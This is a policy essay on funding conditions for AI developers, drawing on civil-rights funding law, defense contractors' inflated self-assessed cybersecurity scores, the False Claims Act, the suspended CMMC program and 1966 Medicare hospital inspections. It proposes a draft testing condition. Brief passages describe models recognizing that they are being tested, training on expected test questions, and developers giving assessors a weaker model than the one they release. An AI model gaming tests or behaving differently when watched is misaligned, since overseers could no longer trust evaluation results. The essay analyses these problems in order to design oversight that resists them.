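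Congress answered with the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, which it passed over President Reagan's veto in March 1988. Under the act, if any part of a university receives federal aid, the condition covers the whole university.

The act covers less of what private companies do. It covers all of a company's activities if the aid goes to the company as a whole, or if the company's main business is education, health care, housing, social services or parks. For any other company, it covers only the plant or separate site that received the aid. If an AI developer took federal money for a data center in Tennessee, a condition with this wording would probably cover only that data center, and the developer could train its riskiest model in Ohio without meeting the condition. To prevent this, a condition on AI would have to name the company and its affiliates, as the limits on chip subsidies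 do for joint research.

### Contractors who scored themselves

Defense contractors provide the best evidence on false certification. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, which NIST published as SP 800-171. One requirement is to ask for a second proof of identity at login. A company scores 110 points if it meets them all and loses one, three or five points for each one it misses, so the lowest possible score is −203.

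For years most defense contractors scored their own cybersecurity and entered the result in a government database. MORSECORP, which works for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

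LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026).

These two companies were caught, so their cases can't show how many others misreport. But the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

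Companies sometimes inflate their scores without planning to cheat. Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors for the Pentagon, has an interest in discrediting self-assessment, but it admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigor. It notes that security staff who report gaps may seem to their bosses to have failed at their jobs. Safety teams at AI companies have a similar problem, because a bad test result could delay a launch that their colleagues are working toward.

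MORSECORP knew its score was −142 for almost a year before the government's database showed it. An outside test of an AI model would be much more useful if the tester had to send the score directly to the agency.

### The False Claims Act

Both companies settled claims under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who were cheating the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot escape liability by choosing not to check whether its claims are true.

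The act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf. An employee files a complaint under seal, and the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the employee receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented the whistleblower against MORSECORP. That whistleblower, the company's head of security, Kevin Berich, received $851,000, or 18.5 percent (Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* describes the suit). The LOGZONE case had no whistleblower and began with a government audit.

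Triple damages make cheating much less attractive. For example, a company with a benefit worth $300 million might be able to comply for $100 million or fake compliance for $10 million. If the government only takes back the benefit, faking is cheaper when the chance of getting caught is below 30 percent. If the company owes three times the benefit, that threshold falls to 10 percent. An employee who reported the fraud could receive $135 million or more, which makes getting caught more likely.

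Settlements can be much smaller than the penalties threatened. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs a small firm about $388,600 when it assesses itself, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). LOGZONE settled for $507,144. If the estimate is roughly right for LOGZONE, cheating was cheaper than complying unless its chance of getting caught was above 77 percent. This comparison leaves out legal fees and any contracts it lost.

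An agency can also undermine a case by continuing to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that payment by the government despite knowing about a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material. LOGZONE's settlement covers bills it sent until March 2025, 13 months after government assessors had given it a score of −170. An agency that knew an AI developer's safety reports were late and kept paying for several years would give the developer a defense.

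The act has two gaps that matter for AI. It excludes claims under the tax code, so it would not cover a developer that lied about its tests to keep a tax break, though the tax authorities have their own rewards for informants. It also applies only to claims for money or property, so it might not cover a developer that lied to get a faster permit. Congress would need to write a separate penalty for lying to get or keep these benefits.

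### Outside assessment, planned and then suspended

In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to verify contractors' claims. After several revisions, it had three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Most companies with sensitive defense information would hire an approved private assessor every three years, and government assessors would check the contractors on the most critical work. The private assessors themselves had to pass a government security assessment. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a company needed a current passing result to win the contract.

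The first phase began on November 10, 2025 and required only self-assessment. Outside assessment was due a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, SecurityWeek reports.

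A September 3 memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) notes that this will be harder to reverse than the original suspension. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes the program as "paused in Phase 1". Contractors still have to score themselves, and the government checks some of them.

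The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. DefenseScoop explains that this excludes the cost of the security itself, because contractors should have paid for it by the end of 2017. The Small Business Administration estimates the cost for a small firm at about $593,800 with an outside assessment, or $205,200 more than with self-assessment.

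The program had too few assessors. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, although many hold nothing sensitive enough to need an outside assessment. By August 2026, just over 110 approved assessment firms had certified about 2,000 contractors. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that granting too many waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

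Davies also objected that an assessment describes a company's security on one day while the threats keep changing, a problem that more assessors would not solve. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said at a conference in September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that assessors asked in response how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Davies conceded that this was still unresolved.

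For AI, the cost and the number of companies would be much smaller obstacles. Perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable models, and all of them could easily afford $205,200. The main shortage would be of people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, many of whom already work for the developers. Davies's objection would be stronger, because a three-year certificate means little when a company releases a new model every few months.

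After six years of preparation, the Pentagon also dropped outside assessment just before most contractors would have had to undergo it, even though the assessors had invested in the program and lobbied to save it. An AI testing program would face richer opponents, so its outside test would have little chance of lasting unless Congress put it in the statute.

### Inspecting hospitals before paying them

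Medicare, the new health insurance program for older Americans, was due to begin paying hospitals on July 1, 1966. Many hospitals, particularly in the South, still put Black and white patients in separate wards or turned Black patients away. The Civil Rights Act's condition on federal money covered hospitals as well as schools, and the government decided that no hospital could join Medicare until officials had cleared it.

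Each hospital reported on its patients and staff. The government then sent hundreds of inspectors, many of them on loan from other federal offices, to hospitals whose compliance looked doubtful. The inspectors walked through the wards to see who shared rooms, and talked to Black employees and local civil rights groups, who could tell them if a hospital had moved patients for the visit. The great majority of hospitals had qualified by the time payments began.

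Because the inspections came first, a hospital that stayed segregated would never receive a payment, so the government did not have to recover money or cut off a hospital that was already treating Medicare patients. Hospitals also had a lot to gain from Medicare, since older people were a large share of their patients. The main gap was that the government did not count Medicare's payments to private doctors as federal aid, so a doctor could keep separate waiting rooms and still treat Medicare patients.

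An agency could use the same order with an AI developer, testing the models already on the market and inspecting the security of their weights before it paid anything. These checks would cover only the models that existed at the time. To cover later ones, the agency would have to pay in yearly installments and check again before each.

### Did the developer run the test, or is the model safe?

A condition can require a process, such as running a test and reporting the score, or an outcome, such as a safe model. An agency can check a process from dated records, for example whether an evaluator had the model on March 3 and whether the results arrived by March 13. A process condition also gives the recipient clear notice of what it has to do.

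A developer can meet a testing requirement by running the test, reporting an alarming score and releasing the model anyway. The defense requirements have a similar limit. Davies complained that they protect data and never mention the machines on a factory floor, so a manufacturer could get the maximum score of 110 and still be easy for an attacker to shut down.

Companies could not satisfy an outcome condition with paperwork alone. Such a condition works when inspectors can observe the outcome, as hospital inspectors could when they checked which patients shared a room. Inspectors cannot tell whether a model is safe by looking at it. Evaluators disagree about what to measure, and the harm may come a year later from a use that none of them tested. An agency that demanded repayment because a model turned out to be unsafe would also probably lose in court, because the company would not have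 had clear notice of what the condition required.

A score limit on a named test is a compromise because it targets an outcome, but one the agency can measure. The limit is only as good as the test, and a developer can train a model on the questions it expects. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer models more often recognize when they are being tested, so a low score may partly mean that the model behaved well because it was being tested. The best available condition therefore combines a required process with a score limit, and has an assessor choose the questions without revealing them beforehand.

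### A draft condition

Suppose Congress lets an agency pay an AI developer $500 million a year for five years toward electricity and computing, and authorizes safety conditions on all of the developer's models. The agency might write this:

1. Scope: This condition covers the recipient, its parent company and every company under the same control (the group). The parent also signs. It applies to any model that the group trains with more than $50 million of computing at market prices, wherever it does so and whoever pays. Computing used for an earlier model counts if the new model builds on it. The duties last until two years after the final payment.
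2. Test: At least 30 days before release, the group gives the assessor the model as it will be released, and a copy without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The assessor tests whether each can carry out the cyberattacks or help make the biological weapons described in Appendix A. The group may not release a model that scores above the limits there. Release means giving access to anyone outside the group, or using the model for the group's own work other than testing.
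3. Evidence: The assessor sends the scores to the agency and the recipient on the same day. The group keeps records of its training runs and gives the assessor a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. Assessor: The agency chooses the assessor from a public list. The recipient pays a fixed fee to the agency, which pays the assessor. Nobody who has worked for the group in the past three years may take part.
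5. Penalty: A late record costs $500,000 a day. Releasing an untested model costs $125 million. Releasing a model that failed costs a full year's payment. If the recipient knowingly submits a false record, the award ends and the recipient repays all of it.
6. Appeal: Within 10 days, the recipient may challenge a score or penalty before three experts who had no part in it. They decide within 30 days. Until then the agency holds the disputed money in a separate account, and the group does not release the disputed model. The recipient may then go to court.

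The fixed amounts let the agency punish a small violation without ending the whole award. Officials never carried out the threat to withhold all of a state's highway money over speeding, and they would probably be just as reluctant to cut off a major AI supplier over a late report.

### Trying to get around it

**Refusing.** The test fee and the records might cost the developer $40 million a year. If the developer releases two major models a year and loses $10 million in sales for each day of waiting, two 30-day waits cost another $600 million, and it turns down the $500 million in funding. The agency could let the assessor start while the developer is still running its own final checks. If that cut the added wait to five days per model, the total cost would fall to $140 million a year and the developer would probably accept.

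A recipient could also take the money for three years and leave just before releasing a dangerous model. The two-year tail is meant to prevent this, though a company that expected to make billions from the model might release it anyway and pay the penalty.

A recipient would gain nothing by training a model through a subsidiary or parent, because the conditions cover its whole corporate group. An independent startup is harder to deal with. The recipient could own 20 percent of it, lend it researchers and let it train and sell the model. The agency could extend the conditions to any model that the group sells or helps to train, but it could not bind the startup itself, which has signed nothing and, after *Landor*, would have no duty under the agreement.

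**Moving to other computers.** The condition applies wherever the group trains a model, so moving a training run to a private data center or another country evades it only if the developer also hides the run. An assessor could compare the training records with cloud bills and chip purchases, but a run on a foreign partner's machines might not appear in either. A developer that hid such a run would be submitting false records, which carries much higher penalties than skipping a test.

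**Reading the definitions narrowly.** As computing gets cheaper, a developer may soon be able to train a dangerous model for $30 million and owe no test under the draft. The agency could fix this by setting a schedule in the original agreement that lowers the threshold each year, so it doesn't have to change the terms after the developer has signed.

The other problem is updates, because a developer may adjust its model every week and each change alters the fingerprint. Taken literally, the draft would require a new 30-day test every time. The developer would reasonably object, and the agency might start ignoring violations, which would weaken its position in court. A better version would require a two-day automated check for each update, and a full test if the scores rose by more than a stated amount or six months had passed.

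A recipient could certify falsely by giving the assessor a weaker model than the one it sells. It cannot report a false score, such as 104 in place of −142, because it does not score itself. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute their fingerprint and compare it with that of the model the assessor tested. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the assessor would have to inspect those servers, or put the same questions to the public version and look for differences in the answers.

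Some of the developer's engineers would know about the switch. Because the benefit is money, the False Claims Act would let any of them sue. If the company had cheated from the start and an engineer came forward after three years, the government could seek three times the $1.5 billion it had paid. The engineer's share of that would be at least $675 million, although a settlement would probably bring in much less.
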